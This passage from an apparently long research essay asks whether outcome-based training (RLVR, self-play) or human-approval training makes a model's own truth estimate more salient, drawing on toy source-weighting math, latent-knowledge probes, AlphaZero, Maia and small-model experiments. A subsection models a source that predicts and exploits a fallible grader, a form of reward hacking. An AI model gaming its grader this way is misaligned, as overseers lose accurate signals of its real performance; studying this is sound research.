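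Refit probes have the opposite weakness. They adapt to whatever training has changed. The 78% in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* came from a refit probe, so it cannot show whether an existing truth feature grew or a new one formed. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found that probes separated honest from dishonest conditions much better after fine-tuning, with AUROC rising by 0.16 to 0.28 in five models. It cautions that the probes may have been detecting traces of the fine-tuning itself. Readers could distinguish most of these cases if studies reported the frozen probe's AUROC, its accuracy at the old cutoff, the refit probe's AUROC and the angle between the two probes' directions.

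## What each kind of reward should strengthen

A very simple model of training predicts which way each kind of reward should push. The numbers are only illustrative, but the model shows what the two hypotheses depend on.

### Competing sources

Suppose a language model has several internal sources of answers, such as its own estimate and the human view, and uses one of them for each answer. It uses source $z$ with probability $q(z)$, the weight of that source. Answers from $z$ earn an average reward of $R(z)$, so the model's average reward overall is

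$$\bar R=\sum_z q(z)\,R(z).$$

The weights have to stay positive and add up to 1, so training adjusts a log-weight $\ell_z$ for each source, with $q(z)=e^{\ell_z}/\sum_{z'}e^{\ell_{z'}}$. Raising $\ell_z$ slightly raises $q(z)$ at the rate $q(z)(1-q(z))$ and lowers each other weight $q(z')$ at the rate $q(z)q(z')$. Multiplying each change by the reward of its source and adding them up gives

$$\frac{\partial \bar R}{\partial \ell_z}=q(z)\big(R(z)-\bar R\big).$$

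Training therefore strengthens a source only if its answers receive more reward than the model's answers do on average. The factor $q(z)$ makes a rarely used source change slowly, because it produces few answers that could be rewarded.

Suppose the model's own estimate has a weight of 0.2 and is right 80% of the time, while the human view has a weight of 0.8 and is right 70% of the time. If a checker gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.72. The gradient is +0.016 for the model's own estimate and −0.016 for the human view. If raters grade the answers instead, and approve 75% of those from the model's own estimate and 90% of those from the human view, the average reward is 0.87. The gradient is then −0.024 for the model's own estimate and +0.024 for the human view.

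If nothing held training back, the better-paid source would eventually take all the weight, however small its advantage. The usual restraint is the penalty $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model. With starting weights $p(z)$, training then maximises

$$\sum_z q(z)R(z)-\beta\sum_z q(z)\log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}.$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $q(z)$ must equal the same constant, because the weights have a fixed sum. So $R(z)-\beta\log\big(q(z)/p(z)\big)$ is the same for every source, which means that

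$$q(z)\propto p(z)\,e^{R(z)/\beta}.$$

With two sources, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by $e^{(R_1-R_2)/\beta}$. If $\beta=0.05$, every 5 percentage points of difference in the first source's favor multiplies those odds by about 2.7.

| Grader | Reward, own estimate | Reward, human view | Own estimate's weight before | Own estimate's weight after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
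| checker | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| raters | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Both hypotheses predict this, but only because of the acceptance rates in the table. The formula doesn't refer to outcomes or approval. If the raters were specialists who looked things up, they might approve more answers from the model's own estimate than from the human view, and training on their approval would strengthen the model's own estimate too. Training with a checker would weaken that estimate on any topic where popular opinion is more accurate than the model. A tester should therefore estimate, before training, how often the grader accepts each kind of answer on the training questions.

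The result also depends on the starting weight of the model's own estimate. With a ten-point advantage and $\beta=0.05$, that weight must start at about 0.12 to reach 0.5. A starting weight of 0.01 rises only to 0.07, and a weight of zero doesn't change.

### Questions on which the sources agree

If the model's own estimate and the imitated human view give the same answer to every training question, they earn the same reward and their weights don't change. Christiano and colleagues describe the same problem with the direct translator and the human simulator, which no reward can distinguish while their answers match.

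In practice the sources would agree on most questions. Suppose that out of 100 yes-or-no questions, both sources are right on 65, only the own estimate is right on 15, only the human view is right on 5, and both are wrong on 15. These numbers give the 80% and 70% used above, and the whole difference comes from the 20 questions where the sources disagree. Training on the other 80 would not change the weights. Training on only those 20 would widen the reward gap from 0.1 to 0.5 and multiply the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

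This matters for choosing a training set. Textbooks are right about much of what a program can check, such as school mathematics. If the human view already includes what textbooks say, a model can become much more accurate on such problems without shifting from the human view to its own estimate.

It also shows that 0.65 is probably too low. The formula applies the penalty to changes in sources, whereas developers apply it to changes in answers. Where the sources agree, moving weight between them changes no answers and so incurs no penalty. If they disagree on a fifth of the questions, the true penalty is a fifth as large, and training on all 100 questions would also multiply the odds by $e^{10}$. The direction of the prediction is more reliable than its size.

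The model uses the same weight for each source on every topic. A real network might rely on its own estimate for algebra and on the human view for folk medicine, and training on algebra would then not change which source it relies on for folk medicine. Bhaskar and colleagues found that open models trained with RLVR on mathematics scored below ordinary instruction-tuned models on WildBench, a benchmark of real user queries. That result concerns chat quality rather than truth, but it is a reason to include disagreement questions from outside the training topics and report them separately.

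### A source that predicts the grader

Checkers make mistakes too. Tests for a piece of code may cover only some inputs, and a program that handles only those inputs will pass. To represent this, we can give the model a third source, which predicts what the checker will accept. It starts with a weight of 0.01, taken from the human view, which now has 0.79. The checker accepts 95% of the third source's answers.

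With $\beta=0.05$, this source ends level with the own estimate, each with a weight of about 0.39. How much it gains depends heavily on the penalty:

| Penalty $\beta$ | Own estimate | Human view | Source that predicts the grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| before training | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | below 0.01 | 0.99 |

Weakening the penalty first increases the model's use of its own estimate, then almost eliminates it. A similar reversal should happen during training. At the start, the gradient for the model's own estimate is nearly seven times as large as the gradient for the source that predicts the grader, because the model uses its own estimate twenty times as often. A measurement early in training could therefore support the first hypothesis, and a later one on the same run could contradict it. Measuring at several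 checkpoints would reveal the reversal.

The third source is a problem only if the grader makes mistakes. If the grader is perfect, any source that gets 95% of its answers accepted is right 95% of the time, and would be a better estimate of the truth. The distinction matters in practice because models sometimes learn to exploit their graders.

The same source gains much less from human approval. With the approval rates used above and $\beta=0.05$, it rises only to 0.03, while the human view rises to 0.96, because the human view already covers most of what raters like. Approval training could strengthen the human view long before it builds a distinct approval feature, so a test that looked only for an approval feature might miss the change. With a penalty of 0.01, the approval feature would end at 0.65.

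### What the model leaves out

The weight $q(z)$ describes how often a source determines the answer. This is only one meaning of salience, the one that steering measures. A network could change which source it uses by adjusting a late step that selects between sources, without changing how it represents them. Steering results would then change while probe accuracy and variance stayed the same.

The sources may also share features. What people say about a question is usually good evidence about the answer, so a model making a sensible estimate of its own would use the human view as an input. Outcome-based training might then strengthen both. If the sources add up instead of competing, the log-odds of answering "yes" are $a\,s_O+b\,s_H$, where $s_O$ and $s_H$ are +1 or −1 depending on whether the own estimate and the human view favour "yes". When both are right, rewarding the answer raises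 $a$ and $b$ equally. When only the own estimate is right, it raises $a$ and lowers $b$. Both are right on most training questions, so the own estimate can become stronger without gaining on the human view. The result of the test therefore depends on $O-H$, not on $O$ alone.

Training can also add knowledge. If practice raises the accuracy of the model's own estimate from 80% to 90%, a truth probe will probably do better even if the model relies on that estimate no more than before. Learning more arithmetic, for example, does not necessarily make a model less inclined to repeat what people say.

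Finally, real training rewards answers, not the sources that produced them. In the example with the checker, 78% of the correct answers at the start come from the human view, because the model uses that view so often. The model could memorise those answers, which would raise its score without changing the balance between the sources. Testing the model on questions that never appeared in training helps to rule this out.

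A difference between RLVR and RLHF may come from the written reasoning that usually accompanies only RLVR, rather than from the grader. Bhaskar and colleagues trained models to reason before answering and scored the answers with a reward model. Their method worked with several training algorithms and two model families, so a tester could use it for the RLHF arm and leave the grader as the only difference.

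### Whether models have both sources

All of this assumes that the model starts with its own estimate, which differs from the human view. Collin Burns, who led the work on contrast-consistent search, doubted this for the models of the time. In a companion post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge…" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022), Burns guessed that their truth-like features roughly matched what a human would say is true, "and that's it". Burns expected future models with superhuman knowledge to represent both the human view and their own estimate.

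The argument for expecting both starts from prediction. Suppose someone shows a very capable model a list of questions too hard for any person, each with its correct answer, and then adds a new question. A good predictor should continue the pattern and answer correctly if it has the knowledge. To do that, it has to represent whether a candidate answer is true, much as current models represent a passage's sentiment because it helps predict the next sentence. Burns adds that one could prompt the model to consider that a truthful, superhuman speaker might have written the text.

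Pretraining rewards predictions that match the text, so it can reward the model's own estimate more than the human view only on text that follows events more closely than it follows opinion. Burns gives the example of a model trained on dated news articles that becomes good at predicting future ones, and tables of measurements would have the same effect. The guess about future models therefore seems reasonable, though it depends on how much of such text the training data contains.

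The guess about the models of 2022 is harder to assess. Wen and colleagues' result on blog-post authors suggests that later models have at least some information that people don't. If a model held only the human view, outcome-based training would have to create the model's own estimate before strengthening it. A frozen probe would then detect nothing, and any improvement would show up only in a refit probe.

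Burns also proposed a test, originally from Beth Barnes, to tell the two features apart. On questions that people can't answer, a feature for the human view should be near 50/50, because people would say they don't know, while a feature for the model's own estimate should be confident. A commenter replied that people are often confident and wrong, especially when they think they have all the relevant information. The guards in the vault example are in this position because they have a clear video of the diamond. The test is more useful for questions where people recognise that they don't know the answer, such as next year's election results, than for popular misconceptions.

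Another commenter expected many truth-like features, as Farquhar and colleagues did, and questioned whether the model's own estimate would exist as a single feature. If a model stores ten unrelated facts, each along its own axis with its negation at the opposite point, then any choice of direction along each axis gives a feature that scores every claim opposite to its negation. Only one of the $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible combinations is the truth. Burns had usually imagined choosing among two to eight candidates, though even 1,024 seemed manageable. Someone replied in the same thread that a network can't hold exponentially many features, because its parameter count limits how many it can store. The commenter seems to have used "feature" for a direction that a probe could pick out, and the person replying for something the network actually computes.

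The commenter with the longer list expected facts to come in groups, such as those that one political party believes and another doesn't. When the truth becomes useful in training, the network could then select the right combination of groups instead of building a new circuit. If so, outcome-based training would correct the human view one group at a time, and no single feature would grow. The model's own estimate would appear to strengthen on the topics that training covered and stay the same on the rest.

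### Rewards grounded in the environment

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make the best-known general case for training on outcomes. They object to what they call human prejudgement, where an expert judges an agent's action before anyone has seen its consequences. For example, a rater might judge a cake recipe just by reading it. They argue that this limits performance, because the agent cannot discover strategies that the rater fails to appreciate. They prefer grounded rewards, which are signals from the environment such as a patient's resting heart rate or a student's exam results.

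Their ceiling corresponds to the second row of the first table, where raters approve answers from the model's own estimate less often even though those answers are right more often. The ceiling exists only where raters reject good answers, so approval training can still reward an answer that no person would have thought of if raters can recognise that it is good.

They also argue that an agent trained on human thought will inherit its errors. An agent trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have reasoned about a physical problem in terms of spirits. Without contact with the real world, they write, an agent becomes an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge. The source model supports part of this. If an agent had only the ancient human view, reweighting its sources would never produce mechanics, and it would need experiments to learn something new. The argument is therefore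 mostly about how an agent acquires knowledge, not how its existing knowledge becomes more salient.

The same is true of their main example. AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. The human proofs were correct, so AlphaProof went further than its examples without having to unlearn a popular error.

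Silver and Sutton's distinction between grounded and human rewards also differs from the distinction between outcomes and approval. They count a person's report of whether a cake was tasty as grounded, since it measures a consequence of the recipe. That seems right, because the question is about the person's experience. But their list of grounded signals also includes "likes", and a like for a false but appealing answer is approval, even though it comes after the answer. They also suggest a reward function that combines grounded signals according to the user's goals and adapts to the user's satisfaction. Training with it would mix outcome and approval rewards. Anyone classifying an experiment should ask whether a false answer could earn the reward by pleasing someone, not whether a human took part.

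### Why capable agents need a model of the world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) give a more formal reason to think that a model must have its own estimate in *General agents contain world models*. They consider an environment with a finite number of states, where an agent sees the current state and chooses an action. The probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ is $P_{ss'}(a)$. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities don't change over time.

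The agent's goals consist of sub-goals that it must achieve in order, and the number of sub-goals is the depth of the goal. Goals can also offer alternatives. In their example, a maintenance robot has to repair a machine or else find an engineer and report the fault. An agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If this holds for every goal up to depth $n$, where $n$ is more than 1, then the agent's choices determine an estimate $\hat P$ of the environment with

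$$\big|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

In the proof, the agent faces a series of choices between two incompatible sub-goals. A competent agent pursues the one that is more likely to succeed, so its first action shows which probability is higher. Enough of these comparisons give a close estimate of an event's probability. For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201.

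In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average. The original theorem covers only agents that see the full state of their environment and never choose at random, which excludes most uses of a language model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents without those restrictions and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model.

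The theorem is evidence against the idea that a capable agent could have only the human view. If people are wrong about what an action does, an agent that shared their mistake would fail at goals that depend on the action's effects. But the theorem doesn't imply that the agent's knowledge of those effects is salient. Richens and colleagues recover the world model from the agent's behavior, not its activations, and they state that the theorem doesn't show how the agent uses the model or what the agent knows. The information could be spread through the network in a form that no simple probe can read.

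The theorem applies to any agent that is competent enough, however it was trained, so it also gives no reason to prefer one grader over another. If the environment includes raters, a competent agent must be able to predict them too. The theorem supports outcome-based training only to the extent that such training is better at producing competence over many steps.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action can act perfectly without having learned anything about the transition probabilities. A model that answers a question and is graded at once is close to this case. The theorem above is much more relevant to training on long tasks with tools, where an early mistake about the world spoils later steps.

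Even in long tasks, an agent can do without some knowledge. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the bound at depth 51 allows an error of 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent may have learned nothing about rare events. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that "world model" is also ambiguous, with uses ranging from video generators to learned simulators. Here it means a table of which events follow which. This table need not include opinions about history or the capital of Australia, which are the usual subjects of disagreement questions.

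If we instead assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model of the world, which may be wrong, the same procedure recovers that model rather than the true probabilities. This is closer to what a tester wants. A tester could check a probe by offering the agent choices whose best option depends on a disputed claim and seeing whether the agent's actions match the probe's reading.

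### Knowledge without sentences

The main objection to expecting a model's own estimate to be salient is that the model might have superhuman beliefs without connecting them to language, as with MuZero, a game-playing system whose concepts have no link to words. When asked about a sentence, such a model might never work out whether the sentence is true. Burns had raised this worry, and someone else working on eliciting latent knowledge developed it in the first long comment under Burns's post.

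The commenter thought this would become more serious once models no longer had pretraining on human text "anchoring their beliefs to human utterances". If a model understands things that people don't, there is no obvious reason for claims in ordinary language to have a simple representation inside it. The commenter's concern is whether the truth is easier to decode from the model than whatever answer minimises its training loss. In the terms of the source model, the comparison is between the model's own estimate and the source that predicts the grader.

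Burns replied by repeating the comparison with sentiment and asking what would make truth in future models different from sentiment in present ones. Burns put the chance that future models would represent truth in the relevant way at 75 to 80%, but most of that came from the possibility that a change in prompting or training would make them do so. The commenter also thought this was more likely than not, at least until models were some way past human level. They disagreed more about how much the existing evidence supported this outcome than about how likely it was.

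The objection doesn't affect all outcome-based training equally. When a program checks an answer to a written question, or an event settles a written forecast, the model has to express its knowledge in language to earn the reward, which helps maintain the connection between its knowledge and language. When the reward depends on whether a long series of actions succeeds, the model can earn it without putting what it knows into words. Yet the theorem gives the best reason to expect an accurate model of the world from this second kind of training. The training most likely to give a model its own estimate may therefore also make that estimate hardest to read with true and false sentences.

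The penalty $\beta$ creates a similar tension. A strong penalty keeps the model's language close to that of a model trained on human text, but it also limits how far outcomes can shift the model away from the human view.

The commenter asked whether label-free methods would work on Go-playing systems that had never trained on true sentences, and Burns was already working on that kind of test. *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero* later reported that contrast pairs revealed directions for concepts in the chess system AlphaZero. Grandmasters improved their play by studying positions that used those concepts.

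## Game-playing systems trained on human moves or on results

Board games allow a cleaner comparison of imitation and outcome-based training than language does. In chess or Go, the human view of a position is the move a person would play, and the outcome is who wins. Researchers can train one network to copy people and another to win, then test both on the same positions. The rules determine the winner, so human rating errors can't affect the reward.

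### Two networks for Go

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without seeing any human games. Its network takes the board position as input and outputs a list of probabilities $p$, one for each possible move, and a value $v$, which estimates who will win and runs from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

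The program learned by playing against itself. Before each move, a search ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, favouring moves to which the network gave a high probability and using $v$ to judge the positions it reached. The share of simulations that went to each move, $\pi$, was usually a better guide to good play than $p$. When the game ended, the winner gave a result $z$ of 1 or −1. Training then adjusted the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

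$$l=(z-v)^2-\pi^\top\log p+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term makes the value predict the winner, the second moves the network's choices towards those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. The result of a game therefore affects the choice of moves only through a search that relies on $v$.

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on amateur games from KGS, an online Go server. The loss had the same form, but $\pi$ put all its weight on the move that the person had played. They then tested the networks on professional games:

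| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| trained on human games, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| trained by self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| larger network trained by self-play, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The error is a mean squared error, scaled so that predicting even odds for every game would score 0.25. The human-trained network's error was 0.043 lower than that, and the smaller self-play network's was 0.073 lower. According to the manuscript's main text, the human-trained network predicted winners better, but the manuscript's table shows the opposite. In play, AlphaGo Zero overtook the human-trained player within 24 hours. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

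The network trained to imitate was better at predicting people's moves, and the one trained to win was better at predicting results, even in games between people. We would expect this under the first hypothesis. But the human-trained network also learned to predict winners, with that term of the loss weighted at 0.01. Silver and colleagues kept the weight low to prevent overfitting. An earlier network had overfitted badly, with an error of 0.19 on the human games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones, which is worse than giving both players even odds in every game. AlphaGo Zero generated 4.9 million new games in its first three days. Its advantage may come as much from these new results, and the heavier weight on them, as from the absence of human moves.

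A network that had never seen a human game chose the professional's move 49.0% of the time, presumably because professionals often play the best move. The larger network, after longer training, matched the professionals' moves slightly more often. So even if a probe could read the likely human move from such a network, this would not show that the network represents people.

AlphaGo Zero also found several standard human corner sequences by itself. After 47 hours of training, it most often played one common among professionals, but it later played a previously unknown variation more often. A tester who measured only at 47 hours might have concluded that training on results leads to human play.

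A language model is more like AlphaGo Master, a program that began by imitating human games and then trained by self-play with the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. Master beat leading professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human play did not limit it to human level. It later lost to the larger version of AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. Master also used hand-designed features that AlphaGo Zero did without, so the match does not show whether the human start caused the loss.

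### Human concepts in a network that never saw people

These comparisons concern outputs. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that learned chess by self-play, to find out what training on results does to a network's internal state. They collected concepts that a program can compute from a chess position, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. Many came from the formula that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, used to evaluate positions, and the researchers added 116 of their own.

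For each concept, the researchers fitted a new linear probe at every layer and at many points in a training run of one million steps. A penalty on the probe's weights limited it to a small part of the activations. The positions came from human games and stayed the same, so any change in a probe's score had to come from a change in the network. As controls, they also fitted probes to the raw board and to random numbers.

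From about training step 32,000, many concepts became easier to read with a probe. Stockfish's overall score was hard to predict before step 16,000, but from step 64,000 a probe ten layers in explained more than 75% of its variance. McGrath and colleagues also tested which concepts best predicted AlphaZero's own value output. Material (the pieces each side has) mattered first, followed by king safety, threats and mobility at about step 32,000. By step 128,000, the network's value for each type of piece was close to what chess books teach.

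The fact that training on results made human concepts more prominent is not clear evidence against the hypothesis, because a human concept is different from a human view. Mobility is a fact about the board, and tracking it would help even a player who had never met a human. A human view would be a judgement about mobility, such as that it matters less than an extra pawn. McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero represents many human chess concepts, but this doesn't settle how far it agrees with human judgements.

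A probe fitted to predict Stockfish's score from AlphaZero's network made some of its largest errors in positions where White could take Black's queen. This was true of all 12 outliers where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did. Stockfish's formula can ignore a half-finished exchange because its search will play the exchange out, while AlphaZero's network has to account for the moves that follow. The probe was fitted to Stockfish's evaluation, but in these positions it seems to have picked up AlphaZero's. A tester could look for the same effect in a language model by fitting a probe to popular opinion and reading through its largest errors.

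After long training, probes for threats and for material imbalance did best at an early layer and much worse at later ones. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Concepts such as control of the centre could be read with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. Measuring only the last layer could therefore make it look as if training had removed human concepts that the network still computed in earlier layers.

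AlphaZero's opening moves show what happens when results don't favour either answer. After the first moves of the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, Black can choose the traditional pawn move to a6 or the Berlin Defence. Grandmasters long thought the Berlin slightly worse, until Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, championed it. In current theory, there is little difference between them. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random seeds. Two of the resulting networks gave the Berlin a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave it less than 8%. Training on results gave the networks no incentive to keep the old human prejudice, but which move each one preferred was then a matter of chance.

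### Concepts that human games lack

It is harder to find concepts that the network has learned and people haven't. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, whose search considers several lines of play and chooses one. They compared the activations along the chosen line with those along an inferior one, then looked for a sparse direction that scored the chosen line higher. This method also uses contrast pairs, but the search already identifies the better half of each pair.

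Most directions found this way may be useless or already familiar, so two filters narrowed them down. The first kept a concept only if it was teachable, meaning that a weaker version of AlphaZero, after training on positions that illustrated the concept, chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. The second kept a concept only if it was novel, meaning that activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than activations from human games could.

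Four grandmasters then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles. All four scored higher on the new puzzles than on the first set, by 6 to 42 percentage points. However, each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in total. If these were split evenly over the three stages, the smallest gain was one extra puzzle solved and the largest was five. There was also no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice.

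Even so, the filters are useful in their own right. The novelty filter is meant to exclude whatever human behaviour already explains, and a test on a language model needs to do the same. The filter is imperfect because a concept that grandmasters understand can be missing from human games if the positions that call for it rarely arise. The corresponding mistake with a language model would be to assume that people don't believe a claim because it is missing from the model's training text.

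### Networks that imitate players

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a chess system that uses an architecture based on AlphaZero's but learns only to predict human moves. Maia consists of nine networks, each trained on the moves of players at one rating level, from 1100 (a weak club player) to 1900 (a strong one). Each network predicted players near its own level most accurately, and its accuracy fell steadily for players further away. The lowest accuracy was 46%, when the 1900 network predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. No version of Stockfish or of Leela, an open-source counterpart to AlphaZero, exceeded 46% at any player level.

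The human view of a chess position therefore depends on which humans are meant. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one, trained on 169 million games, that takes the players' strength as an input. A language model can similarly continue a beginner's forum post or an expert's textbook. A tester who finds that the "human view" has weakened should check whether the model has moved towards its own estimate or only from a beginner's view to an expert's.

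The maximum accuracy of imitation is low, because even the same player will not always make the same move in the same position. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), which models individual players, describes a gain of 2.5 percentage points as significant and about half of Maia's advantage over Stockfish in predicting amateurs. The full advantage is therefore about five points, similar to the gap between the two Go networks. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) argues that move accuracy does not capture the natural variability in players' choices. The share of players who choose each move would be a better label for the human view. For a disputed claim, the better label would likewise be the share of people who hold each opinion.

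The most direct experiment would probe a single network for both the human move and the best move, but no such study seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. An experimenter could start with a network like Maia-2, select positions where most players go wrong, and fit one probe for the popular move and another for the best one. They could then train one copy of the network by self-play and another for the same length of time on more human games. Labels for the best move are easy to get from a strong engine, and in endgames with few pieces they are exact. Because the network would start with the human view, as a language model does, the result would bear on the hypothesis much more directly than anything from AlphaZero.

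### When the right move loses inside the network

The nearest existing study concerns two competing answers in one network, though neither comes from people. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined how Leela chooses moves without search. They switched off its later layers one by one to see which move it would have played at each depth. On many puzzles with a single winning move, the network preferred the right move at a middle layer but a different one at the final layer. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

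The network still encoded information about the solution to puzzles it got wrong. A probe could predict the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 97.0% of cases, Leela's value output was also higher for the position after the right move than for the position after the move the network chose. This comparison slightly favors the value output, because it evaluated positions in which the move had already happened. The right moves were mostly sacrifices, checks and captures, and the network usually chose quiet moves instead.

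Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play. When they steered the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Steering in random directions had much less effect. On a general set of puzzles, however, the steered network also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, so the steering did more than uncover answers that were already there. Puzzles tend to reward aggression, so a more aggressive network would do better on them in any case.

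Leela learned from self-play, so it cannot have learned this preference by imitating cautious humans. The training objective did not encourage it either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the right move. The likely explanation is that such positions almost never came up in training, and a habit that works in ordinary positions carried over to them.

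This matters for both hypotheses because, even with an exact reward, training on results can produce a network whose own estimate is easy to read but does not determine its answer. If a language model's activations favour one answer but it states another, the stated answer may reflect a habit rewarded elsewhere rather than the human view.

### How far the comparison carries over

AlphaZero started from random parameters, so in the simple model of competing sources, it had to build its own estimate from nothing but had no human view to displace. A language model starts with the human view in place, and developers often penalise it for moving away from its starting point. AlphaGo Zero's loss had no such penalty. AlphaGo Master is evidence that training on results can make a network much stronger than the people it first imitated, but Silver and colleagues did not report what happened to its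 internal representation of the human move, which could have faded or survived unused.

The rewards in Go also differ from those used to train language models. The rules of Go decide who wins, so predicting a grader's mistakes could not help AlphaGo Zero. Its search also gave it a better move to copy at every turn, whereas a language model that gets one score for a long answer gets much less information about which steps were right. Games therefore show what training on results can do under very favourable conditions.

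The last difference is what the experimenters measured. AlphaZero's concepts have no connection to sentences, so the worry that a model's beliefs may not be tied to language fully applies to it. Schut and colleagues had to use example positions to convey the concepts they found. A move is also an action rather than an assertion, and a player in a hurry may make a poor move despite knowing better. Language models trained to play tic-tac-toe are an intermediate case, because they begin with human text but play for an exact result.

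## Language models trained with exact checkers

Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 legal positions, and a program can work out the best move in each. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used the game to train three language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm common in RLVR. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each update makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

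The models learned to play much better. Even when the researchers forced the original models to use the required answer format, they chose a best move only 0.4–8.0% of the time, compared with 27–76% after GRPO. To see what had changed inside the best of them, Nagar and Tan reduced its activations at a middle layer to a two-dimensional map. They then measured how well the map's main axis separated positions with different properties, using an F statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them:

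| Property of the position | F before training | F after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 |
| stage of the game | 274 | 2,330 |
| strategic situation, such as having to block | 82 | 194 |
| which positions are mirror images or rotations of it | 26 | 12 |

Training made the stage of the game far more prominent and the turn far less so. The prominence of the strategic situation, the closest thing here to the model's own estimate of the best move, more than doubled but remained minor.

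Probes on the raw activations, however, showed almost no change. They identified the turn and the stage perfectly both before and after training, and for properties that were harder to read, including the strategic situation, the AUROC changed by at most 0.005. GRPO had changed which features dominated the activations without changing which ones a probe could find, so a tester who relied only on probes would have missed the large change in salience that appeared in the map. The sizes in the table are only a rough guide because t-SNE, the mapping method, distorts distances.

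The model's choice of move depended on activations in a later layer. Nagar and Tan took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves. While the model processed one board, they replaced its activations at the answer position with those from the other. At layer 25 of 28, the model then chose the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 when they replaced nothing. The same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 didn't change its choices. Steering along the middle-layer direction for whose turn it was didn't change them either.

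### Countdown

In Countdown, a player combines three or four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. In a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used an exact checker to train Qwen2.5-0.5B on this game. The model had already learned the format from worked examples. The reward was 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one, and 0 for anything else. After 100 training steps, accuracy had risen from 28.6% to 53.5%.

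The model reasons in writing before it answers. Yeung and Ramaswamy fitted linear probes to predict whether the next answer would be correct, and tested them on 406 problems that the model had not trained on:

| Where the probe reads the activations | AUROC before | AUROC after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the token that ends the reasoning | 0.904 | 0.980 |
| confident phrases in the reasoning, such as "this works" | 0.887 | 0.852 |
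| random tokens in the reasoning | 0.562 | 0.562 |

A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 0.974 at the end of its reasoning after similar training. Correctness became easier to read only at that point, when the model had finished working and was about to answer. Random tokens were as informative as before, and confident phrases became less so.

These probes were refitted after training, but the gain does not depend on refitting. A probe fitted before the reinforcement learning had an AUROC of 0.953 on the trained model, compared with 0.904 on the original model. A more serious problem is that each model was tested on its own answers, which training changed. If the trained model's remaining mistakes were more obvious, a probe would find them more easily even if nothing else had changed. Giving both models the same written solutions would remove this difference. The experiment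 also had no control reward, so it can't show that rewarding correct outcomes, rather than 100 steps of practice, caused the improvement.

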